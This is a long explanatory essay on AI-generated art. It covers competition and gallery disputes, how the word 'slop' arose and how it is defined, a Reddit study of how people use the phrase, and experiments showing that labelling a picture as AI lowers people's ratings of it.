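**Disclosure.** The photographer Boris Eldagsen won a category of the Sony World Photography Awards in 2023 with a picture made in DALL-E 2, then revealed this and refused the prize. Nordot reports that he had entered to find out whether competitions were ready for AI images and concluded that they weren't. Disclosure concerns an artist's honesty, and a competition can require it without deciding whether generated pictures are art.

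**Other artists' work in the training data** is the only one of the six criteria that concerns people outside the studio. If a community used it alone, an image made from a one-line prompt to a model trained entirely on licensed pictures would pass, while a collage that took a month would fail if it contained one element from a model trained on unlicensed pictures. Some people will accept that result because they care about consent, but anyone who finds it absurd must also care about effort or control.

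### The case for exclusion and the case for a tool like a camera

People who want to exclude all generated pictures often compare prompting to commissioning. On this view, someone who describes a picture and receives one is a client, however many descriptions they give. Jonathan Brennan, who helped organise the Vault market, told AFP that prompting skips the hard work, the discipline and the "potential happy accidents" of making something. Generators also produce many accidents, so his point is presumably that an artist learns from accidents in the work itself and changes course.

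The economic argument doesn't depend on what art is. Lee Boyd, a street artist who proposed the Vault ban, said that much of the work for illustrators and designers had disappeared and blamed AI. This is one artist's impression, and sales can fall for other reasons. But if Boyd is right, that would be a reason to keep even excellent AI-generated work out of an artists' market, since a market can exist to support the people who sell there.

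The other side's best argument comes from the history of photography. In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), a case over a portrait of Oscar Wilde, the US Supreme Court rejected critics' claim that a camera copies whatever is in front of it and leaves nothing for the photographer to create. The photographer had posed Wilde, chosen and arranged the costume and draperies, and planned the light, and the Court treated the portrait as the product of those decisions. The Vault market also accepted photographs. One stallholder there sold darkroom prints and spoke of the chemicals and late nights that went into them.

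Digital Camera World's *It took far more than pressing a button* argues that going back and forth with a generator until it produces what someone had in mind is a form of creativity, unlike simply pressing a button, though its writer dislikes generative AI. The Getty Museum bought its first AI-generated image, by Matías Sauter Morera, and hung it in a show on the history of queer photography, according to Xtra Magazine's *Why is there an AI-generated image in a queer photography exhibit?* Sauter Morera had originally planned to use a camera. *An open letter to Pope Leo XIV in defence of AI-generated art* (Yavuz, 2026) addresses a pope who has repeatedly criticised AI over its effect on human creativity.

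The camera comparison shows that a person can be the author of a picture produced by a machine, but not that everyone who operates the machine is an author. Photographers know roughly what will happen when they step to the left or wait for a cloud to pass. The effect of adding a word to a prompt is harder to predict, though regional editing and better instruction-following are making this easier. An image made through repeated prompting and targeted edits therefore has a reasonable claim to be art, while one made from a single short prompt has a weak claim.

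That conclusion won't persuade someone who objects to AI art over consent or income. Allen's 624 prompts are relevant to whether he controlled the picture, but not to whether Midjourney should have trained on other people's pictures. Arguments about AI art often stay unresolved because one person is defending the effort behind a picture while the other is objecting to how the model was trained.

### The Belfast Exposed dispute

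Belfast Exposed is a photography gallery in Northern Ireland. From 4 June to 23 July 2026 it showed *Beneath the Surface*, an exhibition by nine graduates of Ulster University's master's course in photography. One of them, Johnny Sheridan, contributed *Galatea*, a series of AI-generated pictures about a failed romance between a man and a robot girlfriend. The gallery called it an "AI based photographic work" about whether AI worsens misogyny or only reflects it.

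Photographers and artists, including Chloe Austin and Brendan Harkin, objected that AI-generated work did not belong in a photography gallery. According to Creative Bloq, online campaigners accused the gallery of promoting "AI slop" and demanded an apology and a boycott. Deirdre Robb, the gallery's chief executive, defended the work as satirical. On 22 July, the gallery issued a statement attributing the views in the exhibition to the individual artists. It held a public discussion on 30 July, a week after the show closed, which was announced in Belfast Exposed's *AI, Art & Society* (2026).

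Sheridan disclosed his use of AI, so nobody could complain of deception, and he says the pictures took "far more than pressing a button". The dispute is therefore about showing generated pictures in a photography gallery and using a model trained on scraped data. These objections are separate. If Sheridan had used a model trained only on licensed photographs, the complaint about scraped data would disappear, but generated pictures would still hang in a photography gallery. Showing the series in a general art gallery would have removed only the complaint about medium.

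The Photographers' Gallery in London shared an AI-generated series with its 285,000 Instagram followers in 2023, and the response was overwhelmingly negative, according to PetaPixel's *‘This is Not Photography’* (2023). One photographer wrote that the pictures went "against all the principles of photography". A photograph records something that was in front of a lens, so even someone who considers generated pictures art could reasonably object to treating them as photography. Some photography venues have accepted AI images. Hangar, in Brussels, devoted a whole exhibition to them during the 2025 PhotoBrussels festival, according to PetaPixel's *Photo Festival Embraces AI Imagery With Intersectional Exhibition* (2025).

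Sheridan has an argument for using an image generator that most users lack. *Galatea* is about the biases in generative models, and the caption presents the pictures as a way to make those biases visible. A hand-drawn version would show only what an artist believes the biases to be. But Sheridan also directed the scenes, so a viewer can't tell which clichés came from the model and which from the prompts. Showing the prompts beside the pictures would have strengthened the argument.

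Tom May of Creative Bloq knew of at least four recent exhibitions that used AI as prominently without a similar row. He puts this down to how they used it. Anadol's studio, for example, compiled its own data, and another show presented AI as a subject of study. He may be right, but comparing five exhibitions that one journalist happened to know about can't rule out other explanations. For instance, none of the four was at a gallery known for photography.

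### Where the public draws the line

People care about telling human work from machine work, but they have not settled where the line falls. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 76% of US adults said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether pictures, videos and text came from AI or from people. The question did not mention work that combines the two, so the result doesn't show how respondents would class a human-made picture with an AI-generated background.

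For *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles (2025) ran an experiment in which 432 people took part in an art competition. Some made pictures with an image generator for prizes, while others evaluated them. Participants thought that AI-generated art required creativity and effort but not skill. When asked who should count as the author and hold the copyright, they most often named the person who used the generator and the artists whose work had trained it.

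The participants saw the user as an author, as defenders of AI art do, but also thought the artists in the training data had a claim, which is the critics' main complaint. People in the experiment rated their own pictures higher for quality, creativity and effort, especially when money depended on the ratings, so competition entrants are likely to overstate how much they contributed.

Some communities distinguish art made by AI from art made with its help without settling on a threshold. The NI Science Festival advertised a show at Belfast's ArtisAnn Gallery that put pictures AI had produced in the style of well-known artists beside those artists' own work, with art that people had made using AI as a tool in a separate group. A separate category lets a venue show disputed work without implying that the dispute is over.

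### Questions for writing a rule

1. **What is the rule for?** A forum that wants to protect artists' income should probably exclude generated pictures however much work went into them. One that wants to encourage practice can allow references, and one that only wants honesty can allow everything with disclosure.
2. **Does it cover the process or the finished picture?** If the process counts, a generated reference or a deleted placeholder breaks the rule, and moderators will depend on artists to admit it.
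3. **Which edits are always allowed?** Examples are clearer than a general phrase such as "minor editing". Noise reduction and colour correction are easy to allow, and object removal needs an explicit decision.
4. **What happens to mixed pictures?** The rule should name generated backgrounds and painted-over drafts, since those are what people will ask about. The options include a ban, a separate category and a required note.
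5. **Does the training data matter?** If it does, the rule has to list acceptable models or say how an artist can show that a model qualifies. It should also cover models that someone has adapted with their own pictures.
6. **What must people disclose?** "Figures drawn by hand, street generated" tells a viewer far more than "AI used".
7. **What can an artist show if someone doubts them?** A rule that bans generated references but accepts only the finished picture as evidence can't be enforced fairly.
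8. **What happens after a mistake?** Sandfall replaced its textures within five days and still lost both prizes. A community that would have been more lenient should write that down before a case comes up.

A drawing forum might adopt these rules: "Post only pictures you drew yourself. You may use generated images as references if you say that you did. Colour correction is fine, but don't post pictures with generated backgrounds or generated drafts you have painted over. If you forget to mention a generated reference, add a note and the post can stay."

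## Deciding whether "slop" is the right word

A drawing forum that bans AI-generated pictures excludes even the good ones, because its rule is about how a picture was made. People who call a picture "slop" are usually complaining about something else, such as its poor quality, how little work went into it or how often they see it without looking for it. Published definitions disagree on which of these complaints matter, so a picture can be slop under one definition and not under another.

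### From pig feed to AI pictures

*Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) traces "slop" to about 1400 and to Old English words for dung and slime. According to Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025), it meant soft mud in the 1700s, kitchen scraps fed to pigs in the 1800s, and eventually anything worthless.

Forum users applied the word to entertainment long before image generators existed. Li and Banks searched archives of 4chan, an anonymous message board, and the earliest example they found was from February 2010. Read suggests in *What is "slop," exactly?* that the slang probably goes back to "goyslop", an antisemitic 4chan coinage of 2016. Language Log's *Ask LLOG* explains it as a word for unhealthy food that antisemites imagine Jews promoting to everyone else. The 2010 post doesn't rule this out, since "slop" already meant bad food in ordinary English and one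 early post can't show when the slang became common. Aleksic argues in *notes on slop* that the antisemitic sense has largely faded but that the word still suggests someone feeding an unsuspecting majority.

People seem to have started calling AI pictures slop after the 2022 image generators came out, according to The Star's *First came spam, now with AI we've got slop* (2024). The usage spread in 2024. O'Toole (2024), in *Word*, found it in a *Rolling Stone* article from that January and in a 6 May post on X by a writer called deepfates, who predicted that "slop" would become the term for unwanted AI content, as "spam" had for unwanted email.

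Two days later the programmer Simon Willison took up the idea in *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content* (Willison, 2024), applying the word to material "mindlessly generated and thrust upon someone who didn't ask for it". His example was an AI-written Microsoft travel guide that recommended the Ottawa Food Bank to tourists. He later shortened the definition to AI content that is "both unrequested and unreviewed".

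Cambridge Dictionary added an AI-related sense of "slop" in June 2025, and word-of-the-year prizes followed. The New Daily's *Macquarie's word of the year is a load of slop* (2025) reported that "AI slop" won both the committee vote and the public vote at Australia's Macquarie Dictionary. Merriam-Webster and *The Economist* both chose "slop", according to Language Log's *Slop*.

The American Dialect Society made the same choice in January 2026. Zimmer (2026), in *2025 Word of the Year is "slop"*, notes that the society's nominee a year earlier had been "AI slop", but "slop" could now stand alone. The society also recognised compounds such as "friend slop", in which the word covers anything mass-produced and of little value. The word may therefore be drifting back towards its older, wider sense.

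### What the definitions require

The Bookseller's *Cambridge Dictionary adds new definition for slop* gives Cambridge's new sense as internet content of very low quality, "especially when it is created by artificial intelligence", so human work can also count. Merriam-Webster's definition covers only low-quality content made with AI, and adds that it is usually produced in quantity. Macquarie Dictionary's *Word of the Year 2025 Shortlist* (2025) leaves out quantity but says that the user didn't request the content and that it often contains errors.

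In *A tentative taxonomy of AI slop*, Mantzarlis (2025) counts content as slop only if it is visibly AI-generated, banal and so poor that it is grotesque. He sorts slop into a two-by-two grid by purpose and form, so that regulators and moderators can choose different measures for different kinds. He also separates most slop from misinformation, because it typically isn't presented as genuine. Because slop must be visibly AI-generated, fewer pictures will qualify as generators improve, even if their makers put no more thought into them.

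The most discussed academic definition comes from Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*. They don't expect anyone to find a sharp boundary between slop and everything else. They offer three features that typical examples share, in the way that members of a family resemble one another without all having the same nose:

- **Superficial competence.** The picture looks as if it took skill, but it lacks substance, craft or anything its maker wanted to say.
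- **Asymmetric effort.** Somebody made it with an easy prompt and far less work than it would take without AI.
- **Mass producibility.** People can turn out any number of similar pictures for a large audience.

Kommers and colleagues add that slop varies in whether its maker had a practical purpose, whether it is personal to someone, and how surreal it is.

Li and Banks define visual slop as AI-generated content that audiences contest, that has "constitutional defects" (faults in the content itself), and that platforms' incentives help to produce and spread. They count being made by a machine as one of these defects, so a picture with no visible flaws can still be slop.

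| Definition | AI origin | Low quality | Little effort or care | Large quantity | Unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willison | Required | Not required | Required (unreviewed) | Not required | Required |
| Cambridge Dictionary | Usual | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Macquarie Dictionary | Required | Required | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Merriam-Webster | Required | Required | Not required | Usual | Not required |
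| Mantzarlis | Required and visible | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Kommers and colleagues | Required | Typical, under a competent surface | Typical | Typical | Not required |
| Li and Banks | Required | Required, but AI origin can be the defect | Not required | Part of platform incentives | Viewers disagree |

Another popular definition doesn't suit pictures well. Furze (2026), in *What is AI slop?*, finds Merriam-Webster's wording inadequate and prefers a Bluesky user's definition of slop as something that takes more human effort to consume than to produce. This is a fair test for a ten-page report generated in a minute, but a viewer takes in a picture in about a second, less time than it takes to type even a short prompt. Adding up every viewer's time doesn't help, because any popular holiday photograph would then be slop.

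Other writers set no quality test. Westbrook (2026), an education researcher, describes AI slop as a loose pop-culture term for AI-generated imagery, some of it realistic enough to pass as genuine. *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026) states that there is no consensus definition. The report, from Columbia's Institute of Global Politics, covers a meeting on the subject that year between 20 people from technology companies, universities, journalism and advocacy groups.

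### What Reddit users mean by it

Li and Banks based their definition on how people use the phrase. They collected 516 posts and comments containing "AI slop", dated from January 2023 to 7 October 2025, from six Reddit forums: r/AIfreakout, r/aifails, r/TikTokCringe, r/youtube, r/instagram and r/FacebookAIslop. Li read them all, gave each idea a short code, and grouped the codes into subthemes and then into four themes. Banks checked the grouping, and they revised it together.

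| Theme | Count | Subthemes |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional defects | 305 | Visual degradation 108, moral transgression 92, narrative inconsistency 63, factual distortion 39, machine origin 35 |
| Algorithmic overreach | 110 | Saturated feeds 43, decline of the platform 41, loss of control 30, inflated engagement 19 |
| User resistance | 103 | Assigning blame 60, risks to society 25, ways of avoiding slop 24 |
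| Entertainment | 80 | Enjoyment 68, nostalgia for the older internet 12 |

The four totals add up to 598 because a text could belong to more than one theme.

Visual degradation covers fused bodies, distorted faces and misspelt signs, such as an exit sign that reads "expror". Li and Banks coded it 108 times, but they coded objections to an image simply because AI made it only 35 times. One of those objections was to an AI-generated picture supporting transgender children. The commenter approved of the message but asked whether some forum redraws AI slop, because they felt the idea deserved a human artist.

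Anyone who writes "AI slop" has already mentioned the AI and has little reason to repeat it. At least one of the forums, r/aifails, exists to collect AI's mistakes, which must have raised the number of comments about them. So the counts don't mean that three times as many people mind the errors as mind the AI. The 108 comments about errors do show that in 2025 many people who used the phrase could point to something wrong with the picture.

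Many of the other defects have little to do with AI. Moral transgression, narrative inconsistency and factual distortion account for 194 of the 337 codes under defects. People complained about puppies abandoned on train tracks, nonsensical plots and false medical advice, all of which a human animator could produce. The complaints about plots also show that much of the discussion was about video, so the figures are only a rough guide to complaints about still pictures.

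Some people used "AI slop" for things they liked. One wrote of some cute cats, "This is the AI slop that I want", and another praised a clip of Donald Trump swimming in a fish tank as "high-quality AI Slop". Others refused to call a piece of AI content slop because they liked it. One creator objected that the label erased the human labour in pieces that combined generated material with a lot of work by hand.

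If people take back the word "slop" whenever they enjoy an AI picture, then "AI slop is always bad" is true by definition, and no good AI picture could count against it.

The study also covers only one site, and only texts that contain the phrase. Li and Banks point out that people may describe the same pictures as "AI spam", "AI brainrot" or plain "slop", so their sample probably leans towards people who already follow the subject. One researcher did the coding, and another might have divided the subthemes differently. The sample ends in October 2025, and complaints about misspelt signs have probably become rarer as generators have improved.

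### A name for a nuisance

The best reason to keep the word is that it helps people object to a kind of behaviour. Willison argued in May 2024 that before "spam" came into general use, not everyone saw that sending unwanted marketing messages was wrong. He hoped "slop" would help people see that publishing unchecked AI content is wrong too. Two years later, companies had adopted the word. Li and Banks report that YouTube's chief executive named "managing AI slop" as a priority for 2026, though that doesn't show that anybody publishes less of it.

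Mantzarlis likes the word too, but he worries that it will lose its specific meaning, as "fake news" did. That phrase originally meant invented stories presented as news, usually to earn money on Facebook. It soon covered many other things, and Trump used it to attack the mainstream press. People already use "slop" loosely enough to apply it to human artists' work.

Some of AI's harshest critics also dislike the word, because they think it understates what is wrong with AI. Bjarnason, in *Slop*, calls it a way of "framing failure as partial success" and quotes the critic Rob Horning, who argues that a fixation on slop makes the spread of AI seem natural, as if bad output were an unavoidable side effect. Willison would accept part of this description, since he uses language models every day and says that not all AI content is slop. The objection is strong only for someone who thinks nearly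 all AI content is bad, because anyone who thinks some of it is good needs a word to distinguish the bad from the good.

### The complaint that the word is too vague

The computer scientist Manoel Horta Ribeiro wants to drop the term. He argues that each of the three features Kommers and colleagues propose also describes plenty of material from before generative AI. Belshaw quotes his argument at length in *The term "AI slop" is sloppy* and agrees with it.

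Phone cameras, filters and automatic captions have long made it easier to produce competent-looking content, and few people call an edited phone video slop. What looks impressive for the effort also depends on the year. Horta Ribeiro imagines a time traveller who takes a 2026 chatbot back to 2019 and becomes a prize-winning writer. Video sites were already full of mass-produced content before generative AI, such as mechanical voices reading Reddit stories over phone-game footage, or hydraulic presses crushing things. He accepts that generative AI changed the incentives for making such videos, but he thinks "AI slop" lumps too many different things "into a single sneer".

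Francesco D'Isa argues in The Philosophical Salon that most human culture has always been mediocre, and that the rare good work grows out of the mediocre work. Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle* similarly finds that, over several centuries, each new medium has produced a lot of rubbish and some lasting art.

The vagueness of "slop" matters less than Horta Ribeiro suggests when there are plenty of clear cases. "Spam" has unclear boundaries too, and people still find it useful. The word can also stay useful while its standard changes with the technology, as "old-fashioned" does. The argument that there was rubbish before AI doesn't account for volume. Nishal, Sax and Kieslich (2026), in *Why AI Slop Matters, but Not Like That*, argue that anyone can now make so much, so quickly, that a difference in degree becomes a difference in kind. An illustrator in 1990 could make a few bad pictures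 a day, while one person with an image generator can make enough to fill a forum in a morning.

Horta Ribeiro's point is much stronger when people use "slop" to criticise a picture or write a rule. An artist who hears that a picture is slop can't tell whether to fix the hands, post less often or stop using AI. A moderator enforcing a "no slop" rule has the same difficulty.

### Who gets the blame

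Dryhurst (2026), in *Why ‘AI Slop’ Is an Easy Scapegoat*, argues that people would be better off if they spent half the energy they put into moaning about slop on imagining other ways to appreciate art. Belshaw thinks it is shallow to blame everything on a technology when the trouble lies in the social structures behind it. A blog post, *Stop Calling It AI Slop*, adds that someone who dismisses a work on hearing that AI was involved has decided in advance, without judging the work.

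This last objection is fair to people who dismiss a picture without looking at it, but the scapegoat charge fits the Reddit users less well. Li and Banks found that people blamed creators, advertisers and technology executives by name, and some wrote of "human slop". In 110 cases they complained about platforms. Some had pressed "not interested" hundreds of times or deleted ten years of viewing history, but still got the same videos. They understood that someone was choosing to recommend them.

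Kommers and colleagues think slop meets a real demand for very specific things that were too expensive to make for a small audience until AI lowered the cost almost to nothing. Nishal and colleagues reply that platforms create much of this demand by designing their apps to keep people scrolling, so satisfying it isn't clearly a benefit. Both can be true of the same person. Merriam-Webster wrote that people found the slop of 2025 annoying and that "people ate it up".

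The two papers also disagree about whether slop could come to seem valuable. In 1939 the critic Clement Greenberg condemned kitsch, his word for cheap commercial art, including popular songs and Norman Rockwell's illustrations. The songs are now American classics and Rockwell has his own museum, so Kommers and colleagues think critics may be misjudging slop as well. Nishal and colleagues answer that critics dismissed spam and clickbait too, and nobody has come to value those. They argue that kitsch gained its reputation because many people shared it and argued about it for years, which can't happen with a video made for one viewer.

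That reply works against personalised videos, but less well against Shrimp Jesus, an AI-generated image of Jesus merged with a shrimp, which many people have shared and argued about.

### Objections that need no visible defect

Some people object to AI pictures however good they look. In *Toward Slop Materialism*, Pepi argues that a formulaic painting in the manner of Bob Ross, the television painter, deserves far more consideration than a machine's output simply because a person painted it. On this view, comparing only the finished images misses most of what makes art worth attention.

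*Deconstructing the Anti-AI Art Discourse* calls this "aesthetic labor fetishism", an attempt to measure a picture's worth by the work that went into it. The objection has some force, because a bad painting doesn't improve when we learn that its painter spent a year on it. But Pepi can value the painter's involvement without valuing the hours spent. People keep their children's drawings because of who made them, and few would call that an aesthetic mistake. Pepi's argument can't, however, support a claim that a particular AI picture looks bad.

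The consent argument is about what the sender imposes on other people. In Pluralistic's *No one wants to read your AI slop* (2026), Cory Doctorow describes strangers who ask a chatbot to rebut something he wrote and email him the result. They don't understand the subject well enough to check the rebuttal, so Doctorow is left to check it, unpaid. He is writing about text, but a generated medical infographic can cause the same trouble if someone sends it to a nurse and asks whether it's right.

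This argument is weaker for most pictures, because checking a picture of a sunset takes no work. Whether anyone asked for a picture is also a poor test on social media, since nobody asks for most of what a feed shows them, including professional photographs. The test makes more sense where people have said what they want, such as in a forum for bird photographs or a search for hair colours.

Consent can also concern the person in the picture. Kommers and colleagues use the example of a child who would enjoy a video of their father dancing in his underwear. Nishal and colleagues point out that nobody in this example asks the father for his consent.

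A picture can also be well made and still strike viewers as slop. A Fast Company columnist called an AI video about a love triangle between muscular cats "well rendered" but found its content "brain-meltingly inane".

### Five cases

Applying the definitions to particular pictures shows where they differ. Shrimp Jesus and the dancing father come from the literature, and the other three examples are invented.

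1. **A careful AI film.** A director spends two months on an eight-minute film. She writes the script, generates every shot, throws most of them away and edits the rest. She posts it to a film forum and says that AI produced the images.
2. **A careless human-made picture.** The owner of a Facebook page pastes a misspelt slogan over a blurry photograph of a sunset and posts it to 40 groups.
3. **Shrimp Jesus.** A page owner posts it to collect likes.
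4. **A useful diagram.** A biology teacher generates a labelled drawing of a cell, corrects two labels and puts it on a worksheet.
5. **The dancing father.** A child generates the video and watches it at home.

| Case | Cambridge Dictionary | Willison | Mantzarlis | Kommers and colleagues | Li and Banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful AI film | No | No | No | Mostly no | Possibly, if viewers reject its origin |
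| Careless human-made picture | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Shrimp Jesus | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Useful diagram | No | No | No | Borderline | Probably not |
| Dancing father | Depends on quality | No | Depends on quality | Yes | No |

Only Shrimp Jesus comes close to being slop under all five definitions, and even it might not meet Willison's short one. If the page owner generated 50 versions and chose the strangest, then somebody did review the picture carefully.

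The sunset is as thoughtless as anything on the list, but four of the five definitions exclude it because no AI model was involved. Horta Ribeiro would say this proves his point. Cambridge's definition suits someone who mainly minds thoughtless posting, because it is the only one here that covers rubbish made with or without AI.

The diagram is borderline for Kommers and colleagues because it took little effort and anyone could produce a thousand more, but it has substance. Suppose the teacher hadn't checked it but every label happened to be right, and she sent it to parents who hadn't asked for it. Willison would call it slop because of how she behaved. Under Cambridge's definition, it still wouldn't be slop because the diagram is good.

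Nishal and colleagues treat the dancing father as a counterexample to the definition he is supposed to illustrate. The video has an audience of one, and the child has a very clear idea of what is funny about it, so it is neither a mass product nor empty of intention. Kommers and colleagues do allow for personal videos, provided that people could mass-produce them, but this is hard to reconcile with their statement that slop is "designed" to reach a mass audience.

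### More exact words

Saying what is wrong with a picture gives its maker something to respond to. The table lists common complaints, with plainer wording for each and what would settle or remedy it.

| Complaint | More exact wording | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The picture contains mistakes | "The lettering is garbled" | A corrected version |
| It passes off an invented scene as real | "This is a fabricated photograph" | The original source, or a clear notice |
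| It is dull | "Generic" or "formulaic" | Nothing factual, since this is a matter of taste |
| Nobody checked it | "Unchecked" | The name of someone who did |
| The poster floods the forum | "Spam" or "engagement farming" | The account's posting history |
| The site keeps recommending it | "I can't turn these off" | A filter that works |
| A model made it | "I'd rather see pictures that people made" | Only a human-made picture |
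| The model learned from artists' work without permission | "Trained without consent" | Evidence that the artists agreed |
| It shows a real person who didn't agree | "Made without her consent" | Her agreement |

Some of these complaints are for the maker, but the one about recommendations is for the platform, because an artist can't stop a feed from showing the same picture forty times. Better-drawn hands won't satisfy someone who objects to AI on principle, so that person can help the artist by stating the objection at the start.

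"Slop" still works as shorthand when several complaints apply at once and nobody has to act on the criticism. Shrimp Jesus is grotesque, easy to make and designed to collect likes, and a friend who hears it called slop will understand. The word is much less useful for the picture supporting transgender children. The commenter who wanted it redrawn liked the idea but wished a person had drawn it, and could have told the poster so.

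## Judging quality apart from the label

People who dislike an AI picture often say it looks bad, but even they may find it hard to tell whether they would say so if they thought a person had made it. In May 2026 an anonymous artist who posts as SHL0MS tested this on X users by passing off a real Monet as AI-generated.

### The Monet that SHL0MS posted as AI

On 12 May SHL0MS posted a picture of water lilies with X's "Made with AI" label, claiming to have just generated it with AI in the style of Monet. According to Lichtenberg's *6.7 million people thought they were ripping apart an AI-generated Monet painting* (2026), it was a crop of one of Monet's own *Water Lilies* canvases, which dates from about 1915 and hangs in the Neue Pinakothek in Munich. Futurism's *Paint It Funny* reproduces the post, which asked people to explain thoroughly "what makes this inferior to a real Monet painting".

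PetaPixel's *Someone Shared a Real Monet Painting as AI and Asked for Critiques* (2026) collected the replies. One person complained that the tree's reflection "bleeds into the lilypads". Another said the reflection was just noise, whereas Monet "actually understood how light behaves on water". One reply ran to 850 words. Many people deleted their replies as the truth came out.

Some viewers weren't fooled. The oil painter Kendric Tonn defended the picture's depth and paint texture, and called it "a very credible Monet", though not a top one. The art historian A.V. Marraccini recognised the brushwork of Monet's late paintings.

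The replies show that people can find detailed visual faults to support a conclusion they were given. This is a good reason to give little weight to a confident critique of a picture by someone who already believed AI made it.

The post doesn't show how much the label lowered anyone's opinion, because it had no comparison group. The question also assumed that the picture was inferior. If SHL0MS had presented the same crop as a minor Monet and asked why it was weaker than Monet's best work, people would probably have found faults then too. Some of those faults may be real, since Monet painted about 250 *Water Lilies* and they can't all be equally good. A proper test would need four groups. Two would be told that the picture was AI-generated and two that it was a Monet. In each pair, one group would get the leading question and the other a neutral one, such as "What do you think of this?"

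The critics were also self-selected, and there were far fewer of them than the headline's 6.7 million. Lichtenberg never explains that figure, but it is almost certainly a count of views. In Meier's interview, *How SHL0MS Turned a Monet Water Lilies Painting Into Viral Performance Art*, SHL0MS mentions thousands of replies and millions of views. Even 10,000 replies would be about 0.15% of 6.7 million, and some replies came from people who liked the picture or recognised it.

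When some people objected that the picture wasn't really a painting, or made general comments about AI, SHL0MS steered them towards a detailed critique of the image, then reposted the critiques so that newcomers could find them in one place. This discouraged a good answer to the question, that an AI imitation is inferior because Monet didn't paint it. SHL0MS adds that for every such post that succeeds, hardly anyone sees thousands of others. If people had been indifferent to the Monet, that post would probably have been one of those.

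### Experiments that change only the label

Researchers can measure the effect of a label by showing people the same pictures, each randomly labelled "human" or "AI". Because the pictures under the two labels are the same on average, a consistent gap in the ratings must come from the labels.

In *Humans versus AI*, Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues (2023) showed 149 participants 30 paintings from Artbreeder, an AI image website. All the paintings were AI-generated, but each participant saw about half of them labelled "human-created". Participants rated how much they liked each picture, how beautiful and profound it was, and how much money it was worth.

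*Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) reports six experiments with 2,965 people. In the first, 119 people rated 28 pictures. Half were lesser-known works by artists such as Warhol and Gauguin, and half were AI-generated in the same styles. More than 70% of the participants said they couldn't have told which was which without the labels.

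Both papers report the gap between labels as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation. It is not the d′ that measures recognition. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. But the papers seem to have used different standard deviations. Horton and colleagues' overall figure matches a calculation based on how much the gap varies from person to person, but Bellaiche and colleagues' figures don't. The middle column shows Bellaiche and colleagues' figures recalculated from their paper's test statistics so that the two studies can be compared.

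| Judgement | Bellaiche and colleagues, as published | Bellaiche and colleagues, recalculated | Horton and colleagues, first experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Beauty | 0.22 | 0.29 | Not asked |
| Skill | Not asked | Not asked | 0.48 |
| Profundity | 0.47 | 0.63 | Not asked |
| Price | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.57 |

In every row, people rated the pictures higher when they were labelled as human-made. The label affected ratings of price, profundity and skill much more than ratings of liking or beauty. In Horton and colleagues' experiment, the gap was 0.45 points on a seven-point scale for how expensive a picture seemed, but only 0.12 for liking.

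The gap in liking and similar ratings may depend on seeing both labels side by side. In Horton and colleagues' second experiment, one group saw only AI labels and another saw no labels. The AI labels still lowered ratings of price and skill, but many of the other differences disappeared, including those for complexity and colour. In the third experiment, labels again changed estimates of price and skill but not of how colourful or complex a picture was. Someone who sees one picture with an AI label is in a situation closer to these two experiments than to the first.

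In the fourth experiment, people estimated on average that a painting with an AI label was worth about a quarter less and took about half as long to make. Their creativity ratings fell by only 8%. People also rated a painting with a human label as more creative if they had just seen one with an AI label.

Horton and colleagues ran their first two experiments in 2017 and 2018, years before Midjourney launched. Few people had used an image generator then, so the labels may have meant something different.

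### Later evidence on labels

Alwin de Rooij's meta-analysis, *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, pooled experiments published from January 2017 to September 2024. AI labels had a moderate negative effect on judgements of meaning, a category that includes skill and creativity (26 studies). They had small effects on feelings such as liking and beauty (27 studies) and on judgements of basic visual qualities such as colour (6 studies).

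Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*, takes the effect on visual qualities to mean that the label changes how people process colour and brightness. The evidence for that is thin, because the participants gave ratings, and someone who has just marked a picture down for lack of skill may also mark down its colours without seeing them differently. Horton and colleagues' second and third experiments also suggest that the effect on visual qualities is fragile.

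The bias in de Rooij's data was stronger among older people and in online experiments than in laboratories and galleries. It also varied a lot between studies for reasons de Rooij couldn't identify. Bellaiche and colleagues found no link with age, but 149 people may be too few to show a weak one. De Rooij points out that many experiments described the AI as an artist working on its own, though artists rarely use it that way. One of Horton and colleagues' labels, for instance, described a program that could imagine and paint "entirely of its own accord". Part of the bias may be a reaction to such descriptions.

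Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Where does the bias begin?*, used a newer generator, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image, to make 200 paintings. They showed each one beside a human painting to about 60 people, who had to pick out the AI one, and kept 94 that people didn't pick out significantly more often than chance. Some of these may still have been distinguishable from human paintings, since a picture that 60% of 60 people identified would also have passed.

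Wang and colleagues then tested when the label matters. In one experiment, some participants had to remember a four-digit number while looking at each painting, which left them less attention for thinking about it. They showed much less bias against paintings labelled as AI-made. In another experiment, a description of about 30 words beside each painting also reduced the bias. Wang and colleagues conclude that the bias arises mostly when people try to work out what a picture means, and less in their immediate impression. That fits the larger effects on meaning in the earlier studies, though the people remembering numbers may simply have paid less attention to the label.

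Asking a chatbot for a neutral opinion may not help. Haverals (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, showed 556 people and 13 AI models passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and versions generated by GPT-4. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels and some saw swapped ones. People favoured passages labelled as human-written by 13.7 percentage points, and the AI models by 34.3. The experiment tested writing, so the size of the gap may differ for pictures.

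### Tests without labels

Label experiments show how the word "AI" changes a picture's rating, but not whether AI pictures look better or worse than human-made ones. To test that, people have to rate both kinds without knowing which is which.

The best-known attempt to judge quality apart from the label is the AI Art Turing Test, which the blogger Scott Alexander ran in 2024. About 11,000 readers judged whether each of 50 pictures was AI-generated, as 26 were, and named their favourite. Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* reports that the median score was 60% and that six of the ten most popular pictures, including the top two, were AI-generated. The two most popular pictures among the 1,278 people who said they loathed AI art were also AI-generated.

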